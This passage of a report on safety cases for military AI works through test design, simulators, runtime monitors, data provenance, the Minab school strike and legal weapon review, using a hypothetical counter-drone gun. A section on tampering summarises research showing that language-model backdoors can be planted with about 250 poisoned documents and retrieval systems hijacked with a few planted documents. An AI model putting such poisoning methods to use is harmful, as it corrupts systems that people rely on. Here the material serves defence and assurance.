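| Other objects on the radar | None, 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 |

Six factors at four levels each give 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. If a live run takes half an hour, testing each combination once would take 256 eight-hour days. Most systems have more factors. Fifteen factors at four levels each would give over a billion combinations, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions.

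Combinatorial testing shortens the list by covering every combination of levels within each small group of factors, instead of across all six. The six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so the team has 240 combinations to cover. A single run covers 15 of them, because it sets a level for every factor. The team therefore needs at least 16 runs, and software for planning such tests typically finds a list of about two dozen. Twenty-four runs would take 12 hours of flying.

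A pairwise list can miss failures that need three or more levels at once. The 24 runs would include a helicopter with a low sun in front of the camera, and a helicopter flying towards the gun, but perhaps never a helicopter flying towards the gun with a low sun in front of the camera. The six factors have 1,280 three-way combinations, and 24 runs can cover at most 480. Some failures need more than three levels. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a medical device fault that involved four values: a dose given, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery.

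Sixty-four runs, the fewest possible, can cover every three-way combination of the gun's factors. They would take four days of flying, which is a short time for testing a weapon. Some evidence suggests that three-way coverage is worth the effort. In a 2023 study of automated driving systems, cited by the US standards institute NIST, Klück and colleagues found every listed type of fault with three-way testing, while random testing and automated searches did not always find them all.

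Combinatorial coverage helps to find failures but gives little information about how often they happen. About six of the 24 pairwise runs would involve a helicopter, and six runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 40 per cent, so large trials are still needed to measure rates. The list of factors also omits any that nobody thought of, such as smoke from a burning hangar.

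A team can apply the same method to data it already has. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage to select test sets that were hard for a model. The data were handwritten digits, which vary much less than pictures of aircraft.

### Testing at the edges and beyond them

The gun may fire autonomously only if visibility is at least three kilometres. Suppose the classifier recognises 96 per cent of drones in time at a visibility of three kilometres, 95 per cent at 2.5 and 70 per cent at two. If the visibility sensor can read 10 per cent too high, true visibility may be only about 2.7 kilometres when the sensor shows three, which is still above the point where recognition drops steeply. If the drop began at 2.9 kilometres, the team would have to raise the limit or buy a better sensor.

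Testers should also break the system's assumptions on purpose. The team assumed that aircraft positions from the civil control tower arrive no more than two seconds late, so testers should delay them by 1.9, 2.1 and 5 seconds. They should cut the link, send malformed messages and overload the computer. The Department of Defense calls this failure path testing. When testers fly ten objects past a gun approved for eight, they are checking that it detects the breach and stops firing autonomously, even if it could have tracked all ten.

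Much of the search for the system's limits has to take place in a simulator. Software can randomly vary the light, weather and sensor noise to produce thousands of scenes, including some no tester would have thought of. It can also search for conditions where the classifier's output changes sharply, so the team can save live flights for those. People who know the real conditions must set the ranges, or the software will waste runs on scenes that could never occur.

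### Checking the simulator against live trials

The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it. To validate a simulator, the gun's team should run the gun's actual software in it, record the predictions for a set of test cells, and then fly those cells in live tests. The set should include cells the engineers did not use to adjust the simulator.

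A simulator can match the average result of live tests and still be badly wrong. Suppose it predicts that the classifier will recognise drones at 1,050 metres on average, and the average in live flights is 1,040. The standard deviation is 40 metres in the simulator but 150 in the live flights. The gun must commit to a target at 960 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, the classifier recognises about 1 drone in 80 too late in the simulator, but 3 in 10 too late in live flights. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to compare variability as well as averages.

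Running the simulator faster than real time can also make it less realistic, because some decision software works properly only at normal speed. A team that plans to replay 600,000 tracks in 17 hours should check that the classifier gives the same answers at that speed as it does at normal speed.

A strong result in simulation is only a first step. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. To claim that the program could do the same in a real aircraft, a team would need test flights showing that the simulator represented the aircraft, its sensors and its opponent well enough.

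### Testing against an enemy

If the gun stops 97 per cent of drones on average but only 60 per cent when they come out of a low sun, an enemy who learns this will wait for a low sun. The safety case should therefore report the results for the worst test conditions separately, with enough repeated runs to show that they are not due to chance.

Jamming disrupts a signal that the gun needs. Testers must show that the gun detects the loss within a stated time, stops relying on old data and switches to a behaviour that the team chose in advance. They do not have to show that it works under all jamming. Decoys draw fire away from real targets, so testers must measure how many the gun can engage before it runs short of ammunition or time, and how many real drones get past it meanwhile.

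Misleading inputs are signals or images that an enemy designs to make the system give a wrong answer. A useful claim is that no single false input can make the gun fire at a crewed aircraft, because both the classifier and the transponder check would have to be wrong. Testers can check this by falsifying one source at a time. The claim would not cover a helicopter with its transponder off. Corrupted training data need separate evidence, because that attack happens before the trials begin.

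An independent team can play the enemy, but its results do not give a failure probability. A safety case is more accurate if it reports what the team tried and found, for example that six specialists with full access to the classifier spent four weeks looking for a way to cause a wrongful shot and found none. The Department of Defense acknowledges that there are few proven techniques for testing vulnerabilities an enemy could exploit, and that adversaries hide their capabilities and mislead observers about their plans.

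Testers may also lack good models of enemy equipment. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The office adds that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. Rushed testing adds to the danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the launch of a think-tank report that "the adversary always gets a vote" and that the Pentagon will discover its systems' failures on the battlefield if it fields them as fast as possible.

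### Monitors and fixed limits

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the system while it operates and can override it. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. The gun's monitor could check that the weather, the tower link and the number of tracked objects are within limits. It could also check for signs that the classifier is unreliable, such as a label that keeps changing.

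Conventional limits can protect aircraft even when the classifier is wrong. For example, the monitor can block fire near any aircraft that the tower reports. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers 140 metres in two seconds, so the blocked zone needs an extra 140 metres to allow for data that are two seconds old. If the data are five seconds old, the monitor should detect this from the time stamp and block all autonomous fire.

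Monitors can also block correct shots. The classifier recognises 95 per cent of drones, and the safety case requires the gun to engage at least 95 per cent. If a monitor for unfamiliar images wrongly blocks shots at 2 per cent of the drones that the classifier recognises, the gun will engage only about 93 per cent of all drones. The team must then improve the classifier, adjust the monitor or ask the risk owner to accept a lower figure. It also has to test the monitor, which adds software and uses computing power.

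The Department of Defense holds that autonomous software can be certified on weaker evidence if it has a validated monitor. This is reasonable for dangers that the monitor can detect, such as firing towards the runway. But the monitor cannot recognise a helicopter that has no transponder and is missing from the tower's data, so for that case the evidence on the classifier must be as strong as it would be without a monitor.

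### Failing safe or continuing to operate

Once a monitor detects a problem, the gun must either fail safe, by holding fire, or fail operational, by continuing the defence in some form. Suppose the tower link fails during an attack. Every 25 drones that get through kill two people on average, and a wrongful shot at an aircraft also kills two. If the team simply counts lives, the gun should hold fire only when the chance that its target is a crewed aircraft exceeds about 1 in 26.

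That threshold would be a poor rule because it would allow far more wrongful shots than the limit in the safety case and would shift risk from the base to people flying past. The team also doesn't know the chance of a mistake when the link is down, because its trials assumed a working link.

An intermediate mode is often better than either extreme. The gun could keep tracking but require the operator to select each target, or it could fire autonomously only into a narrow arc that is closed to all aircraft. Each mode needs its own tests, including tests of switching into it while a drone is approaching. The risk owner should decide beforehand which mode applies to each fault and level of threat, because an operator cannot weigh these risks in four seconds.

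Stopping can be dangerous for other machines too. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a boat that stops at sea becomes an obstacle.

### Field trials and accidents

During a US Navy test of autonomous boats off California in 2025, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, a boat from another maker hit it and vaulted over its deck. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes another accident a few weeks earlier, in which an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention.

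An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Department of Defense lists such failures among the risks of autonomous systems, since a system can fail even when each component works. Test cells based only on weather and targets would probably have missed both accidents. The team would also have needed cells for a stalled boat ahead, a lost message and a boat under tow.

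The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet designed to fly with crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new high-performance design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Test flights resumed in May after a software fix and a joint review with the Air Force.

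Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. His argument is fair because the fault destroyed a prototype before any unit depended on the aircraft. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on testing military AI by the think tank CNAS, similarly recommends adapting safety rules for tests because uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life. But the capsized support boat shows that people may still be close to an uncrewed machine, so a test needs its own safety argument.

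Successful trials are harder to assess because companies usually describe them in general terms. HII tested two autonomous boats at sea in December 2025. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) reports that the tests included government-led assessments of autonomy and trials in degraded environments. They are therefore better evidence than a company demonstration alone.

HD Hyundai and Anduril demonstrated a 368-ton autonomous vessel near Long Beach for about three and a half hours. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports the companies' claims that it navigated by itself, accepted new missions and responded to system failures. A few hours in one place can include only a small range of weather, traffic and faults. A useful record for a safety case would list the conditions tested, with the number of runs and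 failures in each.

### Shortages of test ranges and staff

Even a good test plan may be impossible to carry out. The Department of Defense describes its test infrastructure as outdated because it was designed for older kinds of system. Few tools exist, and programmes built many of them for their own use, so other programmes cannot easily reuse them. CNAS therefore recommends common, validated simulation tools. DOT&E wants more airspace for open-air tests, a greater variety of jammers and radar emitters, and realistic stand-ins for swarms of drones.

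Qualified staff are also scarce. Many testers have no experience with autonomous systems, and many AI specialists have never tested a weapon. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered cuts at DOT&E, the office that independently oversees operational testing. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

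The cuts matter most for weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of a fast-track route for new weapons, yet its list included only 15 such programmes in February 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". In another report, GAO called for involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly with digital twins. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of that report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

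Missing evidence is just as important when a team lacks the facilities to gather it. Britain's Ministry of Defence says that teams that cannot yet meet its AI requirements should understand the risk and plan how to comply. If no test range can reproduce the jamming that the gun is likely to face, its safety case should list those conditions as untested, and the commander should not allow autonomous fire in them until the team has the evidence.

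## Showing that the data are sound

The gun's classifier learned from one set of pictures and was tested on another, and in service the gun relies on maps and on aircraft positions from the control tower. An error in any of these data can cause a wrongful shot even if the software works as designed. The safety case therefore has to show that the training data fit the task, that nobody has tampered with them, and that the data reaching the gun in use are correct and current. Each point needs separate evidence, because evidence that the training pictures are sound doesn't show that the maps are up to date.

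### Whether the training data fit the task

Under JSP 936, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Suppose the gun's team has 60,000 labelled pictures and checks them for each of these properties.

**Relevant** data suit the behaviour that the system needs within its operating conditions. The team compares the record of each picture with those conditions and finds that 40,000 came from aviation photographers, with the aircraft filling the frame. The gun has to recognise a helicopter almost a kilometre away, when it is a small dark shape against a cloud, so only the other 20,000 pictures are relevant.

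**Complete** data cover the whole range of inputs that the system could meet. To check this, the team can reuse its table of test factors and count the pictures for each of the 1,280 three-way combinations of conditions. If 90 combinations have no pictures, and most of those involve a low sun in front of the camera, the team must film more aircraft at dawn and dusk or forbid autonomous fire in that light.

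**Balanced** data contain enough examples of rare things for the model to learn them. Only one track in 4,000 at the base is a hostile drone, so a training set with the same mix would contain almost no drones. The Ministry of Defence accepts that rare classes may need to be over-represented. But if half the training pictures show drones, the classifier overestimates the chance that an object is a drone. When it gives a probability of 99 per cent, the real chance at the base is only about 2 per cent. The team should therefore set the firing threshold using tracks in their real proportions.

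**Accurate** data reflect the real application, including the sensor and the labels. Pictures from an older camera may be sharper or noisier than those from the gun's own camera. To check the labels, a second person can label a random sample without seeing the first label or the classifier's answer. If 1 label in 200 is wrong, 10,000 test pictures contain about 50 wrong labels. Most will look like classifier mistakes, and somebody will investigate them. The dangerous case is a helicopter that the first labeller and the classifier both called a drone, because the test counts it as a correct answer.

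### Why developers must not see the final test set

The Department of Defense distinguishes four types of dataset in Manual 5000.101.

| Dataset | Purpose | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Real data, synthetic data or both |
| Validation | To check how learning is going and adjust the model's settings | The same population as the training data |
| Test | To find the finished model's abilities and limits | Possibly the same population again |
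| Independent test | To judge the model under realistic conditions | Separate examples, real or synthetic, including new conditions and faulty inputs |

Developers and testers share the test set so that both measure the model in the same way, but only the testers hold the independent test set. British terms differ, which can confuse a reviewer of a joint project. In JSP 936, developers use "test data" to decide whether the model has learned enough, and a separate team uses "verification data" to check it.

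As in AMLAS, the secrecy keeps developers from tuning the model to the final test. The Ministry of Defence calls such tuning tempting and asks for evidence that the design works best in the expected conditions of use. Developers can also leak test answers into training by accident, through the way they divide their data. Suppose the gun's 20,000 useful pictures are frames from 200 films, and the team sets aside a random fifth of the frames for testing. Almost every film then contributes frames to both the training and test sets, so the classifier can score well by recognising the same helicopter on the same afternoon. Dividing the data by film would be better, and filming the final test set at another base in another month would be better still.

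The ministry also recommends checking that the parts of a divided dataset have the same characteristics as the whole. This makes the comparison fair, but if the original films contain no helicopters at dusk, neither will the test data. That is a strong reason to collect verification data separately where possible and to include cases on and beyond the edge of the operating conditions, as the ministry also advises.

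### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial examples, such as computer-generated pictures of helicopters in a low sun. They can fill gaps where real flights would be slow or dangerous. But a picture that looks right to a person may still give a model a false cue, like the trees behind the helicopters in an earlier example. The Ministry of Defence therefore wants teams to validate synthetic data from the AI's perspective.

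Suppose all the gun's low-sun pictures of helicopters are synthetic and all its low-sun pictures of drones are real. If the drawing software makes edges slightly too crisp, the classifier may learn that crisp edges mean "helicopter". It would pass any test that uses pictures from the same software but fail with a real helicopter. The team can look for this kind of cue by training a second network to tell real pictures from synthetic ones. If that network succeeds easily, the gun's classifier could be using the same difference.

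A more direct check is to train the classifier with and without the synthetic pictures, and test it each time on real pictures held back from training. If it recognises 240 of 300 real low-sun helicopters when trained without the synthetic pictures and 285 when trained with them, the synthetic pictures are helping. The Department of Defense also allows synthetic data in the independent test set, but they are riskier there because flaws in a test set may never be found, whereas a test on real pictures will expose poor training data. A safety case should give the results on real and synthetic pictures separately.

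### Whether anyone has tampered with the data

The four properties are recommendations, but the Ministry of Defence requires teams to record the provenance of their data, meaning where the data came from and what happened to them, from collection until the AI uses them. Teams must also put the data under configuration control at least as strict as that for the AI itself. Nobody can then change a file without leaving a record, and the team can say exactly which data produced, for example, version 3.2 of the classifier. The rule also covers descriptive information attached to the data, which is sensible because a changed label can do as much damage as a changed picture.

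For the gun, each picture's record would name the camera, the place, the date, the labeller and any later editing. It would also hold a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anybody alters a single pixel. If the team learned that an intruder had access to a computer on which one labeller had labelled 1,800 pictures, it could use the records to find and remove those pictures, then retrain the classifier and test it again. Without the records, it would have to distrust all 60,000 pictures. A fingerprint can show only whether a file has changed since the code was calculated, so it cannot reveal that a picture was already false.

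Provenance is hardest to establish for bought components. The ministry requires assured and documented provenance for all training and test data, including data from third parties and from the ministry itself. Suppliers that build on other people's software or data must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The gun's supplier may have started from a free image model whose makers collected millions of pictures from the web, in which case the record lacks the earliest part of the data's history. A closed commercial model may come with no record of its training data. The safety case should state any such gap and rely more on safeguards that do not depend on the model, such as the transponder check.

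These records matter because a small amount of bad data can be enough to compromise a model. Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that whether an attack on a language model succeeds depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, reports that as few as 250 documents can be enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. It also reports that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of a public collection of some 400 million captioned pictures for about $60.

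The finding weakens spot checks as a defence. If 250 of the gun's 60,000 pictures were poisoned, a reviewer who drew 500 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of drawing at least one. With 250 poisoned pictures in a collection of 60 million, the chance would be 0.2 per cent. Both figures assume that the reviewer would recognise a poisoned picture on sight, which a skilled attacker would try to prevent.

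The experiments covered only a few kinds of backdoor, all in language models, so the figure of 250 may not apply to an image classifier. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models later receive, but their results suggest that further training on clean data may remove some of them. They recommend filtering data before training and searching the finished model for hidden behaviour.

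Ordinary testing provides almost no evidence about whether a system has a backdoor whose trigger the testers do not know. The gun could classify 600,000 tracks correctly and still fail whenever a certain pattern appeared on a drone's wing, if none of those tracks contained the pattern. A team that finds no tampering can truthfully report that result and how it searched, but not that the data are free of tampering.

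An attacker can also tamper with a system's data after training. Some decision-support systems look up documents before they answer a question. The same survey describes an attack on such systems that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five planted documents for each question.

### Whether the data in use are current: the strike on Minab

Old data can be as deadly as planted data. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

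The Pentagon is not known to have published its investigation, so most information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay the release until after the elections at the earliest.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, the Los Angeles Times reports. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, later created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency,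 according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

The targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records, and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, according to a CNN report that SAN summarises in *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In a text published by KEYT, CNN's sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency". Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, leaving fixed sites largely unverified.

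None of these accounts blames AI for mistaking the school for a military building. The record already contained the wrong classification when it went into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and command software. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day, but the officials' account does not establish how much the software contributed to that. This evidence is not enough to support the earlier version in War on the Rocks, in which an algorithm identified the school as a target.

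The officials also blamed staff cuts and the rush to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error.

UN investigators judged the strike more harshly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. They also concluded that the failure to update and verify the intelligence went beyond negligence. The State Department rejected their findings. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that they also found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the strike was based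 on a second piece of unverified information as well as an old record.

Tests of the targeting software alone would not have revealed the error, since a program that handled every record perfectly would have passed on the wrong label. A safety case for such software needs a separate claim that no target record is older than a stated limit. Suppose 1 fixed site in 100 changes its use each year. Out of 1,000 sites, about 96 would have changed if analysts last checked them ten years ago, and about five if they last checked them six months ago.

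The software should also block an expired record until a named person has compared it with recent imagery, because Minab showed that commanders in a hurry can bypass a warning. The block will delay some strikes on real military targets, and commanders will want to override it. Any override should require a written reason. The Ministry of Defence also recommends that a relevant expert check the output when AI supports risky decisions. That expert needs access to the original evidence, since at Minab the output alone would have shown only a military site.

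The counter-drone gun could fail in the same way. Its map marks the cleared ground where shells and wreckage may fall. If a farmer has put up cabins for seasonal workers there since the last survey, the wreckage could kill the people in them. Aircraft positions are dangerously out of date after two seconds and the map perhaps after a month, so each data source needs its own age limit.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

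| Evidence | Sign that it is hollow |
|---|---|
| The number of training pictures for each combination of conditions | The team gives only a total, such as "two million images" |
| The dates and places at which the team collected each dataset | Frames from the same film appear in both training and test data |
| Results on real pictures wherever the team trained on synthetic ones | The same software drew the training and test pictures |
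| The full history of pictures that the reviewer has picked | The supplier picks the examples, or the history begins on the day of delivery |
| A description of how the team searched for tampering and what it found | The team simply states that the data are clean |
| The date on which somebody last checked each target or map entry against the real place | The only date is that of the last edit to the file |
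| A log of expired records that people used anyway, with reasons | The log is empty after a busy exercise |

A label such as "verified" is not enough to show that a record is sound. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) said the Minab school had been on "lists of verified targets". A reviewer can test the records in an afternoon by choosing ten training pictures and ten map or target entries at random and asking the team to trace each one to its source. If the team cannot trace these 20 items, its assurances about the rest deserve little weight.

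## Showing that the system can be used lawfully

The claim that a force can use the counter-drone gun lawfully needs its own argument, because the law's categories differ from those in the gun's safety case. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, mainly protects civilians, the wounded and people who have surrendered. If the crew mistakenly shoots down a helicopter from its own side, it may not have broken this law, terrible as the accident is. But it may break the law by knowingly destroying a farmer's harmless camera drone, even though nobody is hurt.

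Lawyers distinguish between a weapon and its use. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian with it commits a crime. The weapon review covers the weapon itself, before a force adopts it. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on the target, the place and the moment, so the base commander has to judge this before allowing the gun to fire autonomously.

### Who has to review a new weapon

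Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not.

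Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the protocol have the same duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that they do. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, notes that many lawyers consider the customary duty narrower, but sees growing agreement that every state must at least ensure it can use its weapons lawfully.

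The disagreement affects American weapons less than it might seem, because the Pentagon's own policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Pentagon lawyers ask much the same questions as British lawyers do. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for certain autonomous weapons, and in 2026 the Pentagon set time limits for legal reviews. But the United States can change this policy at any time, whereas a treaty obliges Britain to review its weapons.

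Even among parties to the protocol, a review is far from certain. Kwik describes compliance as generally low, and few states reveal how they conduct their reviews.

### The weapon review, step by step

Reviewers start with **specific bans**. Treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind people permanently and, for states that have joined the relevant treaties, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. For the gun, reviewers need the specifications of the ammunition and any laser rangefinder. Suppose the gun fires exploding shells that weigh 350 grams. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 bans exploding projectiles under 400 grams, but states now generally read the ban as protecting people from bullets that explode in the body, and air forces have long fired light exploding shells at aircraft. The review should record this reasoning and limit the shells to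 use against drones.

The reviewers then consider **unnecessary suffering**. A weapon must not, by its nature, cause injuries to enemy fighters that serve no military purpose. The evidence comes from ammunition tests that examine properties such as the size and material of the fragments. The classifier hardly matters here because it affects who is hit rather than how severe their injuries are. If the army already uses the same shell in another gun, the reviewers can rely on much of the earlier review.

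Most questions about AI arise when the reviewers ask whether the weapon is **inherently indiscriminate**. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that states may not use a weapon that they cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC considers this rule especially relevant to opaque systems, such as those that continue to learn after activation, because users may be unable to predict what such a weapon will attack.

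The legal reviewers need the error rates from the gun's trials, the results for the worst test conditions and proof that version 3.2 of the classifier does not learn in use. They also need to know what nobody tested. Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", but according to Kwik, many lawyers think a review need only cover the weapon's normal expected use. The gun could probably pass a review limited to normal use, because its operating conditions describe that use in detail.

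Reviewers can also attach conditions to their approval, which the force then writes into its operating procedures. If they approve the gun only for use in daylight and with a working link to the civil control tower, those limits become part of both the legal approval and the safety case, and a commander who ignores them can no longer rely on either.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

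Approval of the weapon does not make every shot lawful. Three rules govern each attack, and each needs different evidence.

| Rule | What the lawyer needs from the engineers | What a test can show | What the commander must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distinction:** attack only fighters and military objectives | Error rates for each kind of protected person or object | How often the system takes an airliner for a drone in stated conditions | Whether the drones likely to appear today belong to the enemy |
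| **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected | Where shells and wreckage fall, and who may be there | How often dangerous fragments leave a marked area | How much it matters to stop the drone, and how much harm would be excessive |
| **Precautions:** take all feasible steps to spare civilians | A list of safeguards, their failure rates and the alternatives | Whether the gun stops in time when an aircraft appears | Which further steps are feasible in this operation |

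With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make these judgements earlier. A soldier with a rifle can assess each target before firing, but the gun's commander doesn't know which object will trigger a shot, or exactly when. The ICRC therefore expects users to assess in advance "any and all possible strikes" across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including foreseeable changes in circumstances. It thinks users can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

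To assess **distinction**, the lawyer needs error rates for legal categories, but the classifier does not use those categories. It counts both an enemy fighter jet and an air ambulance as "crewed aircraft", although the jet is a lawful target and the ambulance has special protection. Suppose 20 of the 730 encounters a year with crewed aircraft involve air ambulances, and the classifier makes all its mistakes in those 20. It could then meet its limit of one mistake in 146,000 encounters while mistaking an air ambulance for a drone once in every 4,000 encounters with one, so the lawyer should ask for a separate error rate for air ambulances.

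Civilian drones are a harder problem, because shooting one down can be unlawful even when the classifier has correctly identified it as a drone. A surveyor's quadcopter may be the same model as one that the enemy has fitted with a grenade. If four civilian drones stray into the gun's arc each year while it is live, and it engages 95 per cent of the drones it meets, it will shoot down nearly all four, and better drone recognition would raise that number.

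The ICRC sees less difficulty with objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, than with those that are military only because of their current use. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. A commercial drone's status also depends on its use. The commander can close the airspace, warn local operators and ask civilian drones to broadcast their identity. These steps make it much more reasonable to believe that any drone heading for the base is hostile, although a stray drone does not become a military objective just by entering closed airspace.

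**Proportionality** concerns harm to civilians that the commander expects but does not intend. The gun's safety case allows dangerous fragments to land outside the cleared ground in 1 of every 10,000 engagements. If such fragments would normally hurt somebody 1 time in 100, the risk is one in a million per engagement. If a village is holding a fair just outside the cleared ground, and stray fragments would hurt somebody half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000. A range trial can support the figure for fragments, and a count of visitors can support the estimate of how often they would hurt somebody, but neither determines whether the risk is excessive.

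Whether autonomous fire is proportionate depends partly on the drone. Stopping one that carries a bomb towards a barracks brings a greater military advantage than stopping one that carries only a camera, but the gun's software cannot distinguish between them. The commander could therefore assess the worst case, in which the gun hits the drone of least military value over the most crowded ground. If the expected harm would not be excessive even then, autonomous fire is proportionate for the whole period. Otherwise the commander can narrow the arc, select targets individually or wait until the fair is over. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers could build safeguards for proportionality into such software.

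**Precautions** in attack include verifying targets, choosing the means and methods that endanger civilians least, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For the gun, the transponder check and the tower's data help verify targets. Testers can measure how often the stop button works within four seconds, but that doesn't show how much control the operator really has.

The lawyer should also ask what else the base could do. Suppose the tower agrees to hold departures during alerts, which cuts encounters with crewed aircraft while the gun is live from 730 a year to 73. If the mix of traffic stays the same, the expected number of wrongful shots at these aircraft also falls by nine-tenths, with no change to the software. The commander would struggle to explain why this arrangement was not feasible if it only delayed a few flights, but might be able to if it would strand aircraft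 that are short of fuel.

Lawyers and crews can practise these judgements before the gun goes into service. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the UN's disarmament research institute has developed a field manual with realistic land, sea and air scenarios and questions for legal analysis. The gun's team could write similar scenarios for the fair, the air ambulance and the surveyor's drone, and record which facts the commander needed but did not have.

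### Whether targeting software needs a review

Article 36 covers a "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is any of these. Those who oppose reviewing it argue that software which recommends targets doesn't apply force, and that a person makes the decision, which the law already governs. They compare the software to maps, binoculars and spreadsheets, which also help forces choose targets but don't go through weapon reviews.

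The argument for reviewing decision-support software is that it can shape an attack as much as the missile does. Assaad and Dorsey want armed forces to build legal requirements into these systems from the planning stage and to review the systems under Article 36. Kwik assumes for the sake of analysis that Article 36 requires such a review, but acknowledges that this is still debated. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, so it does not settle whether they must be reviewed.

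A review that examined only the software would miss problems in how a force uses it. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle pass the formal test of Article 36. They think the main problem is how a force uses such systems, since a very large number of recommendations can leave people too little time to check them.

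The argument for review is even stronger when software identifies a person or place to attack. Unlike a map, such software may rank houses by the likelihood that a fighter lives there. Reviewers should examine it together with the procedure for using it, including how many recommendations each officer must check per hour. Software that only plans fuel deliveries does not need a weapon review. As in the safety case, the headquarters software should be part of the gun's review if its labels can determine what the gun shoots at.

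### Whether a software update needs a new review

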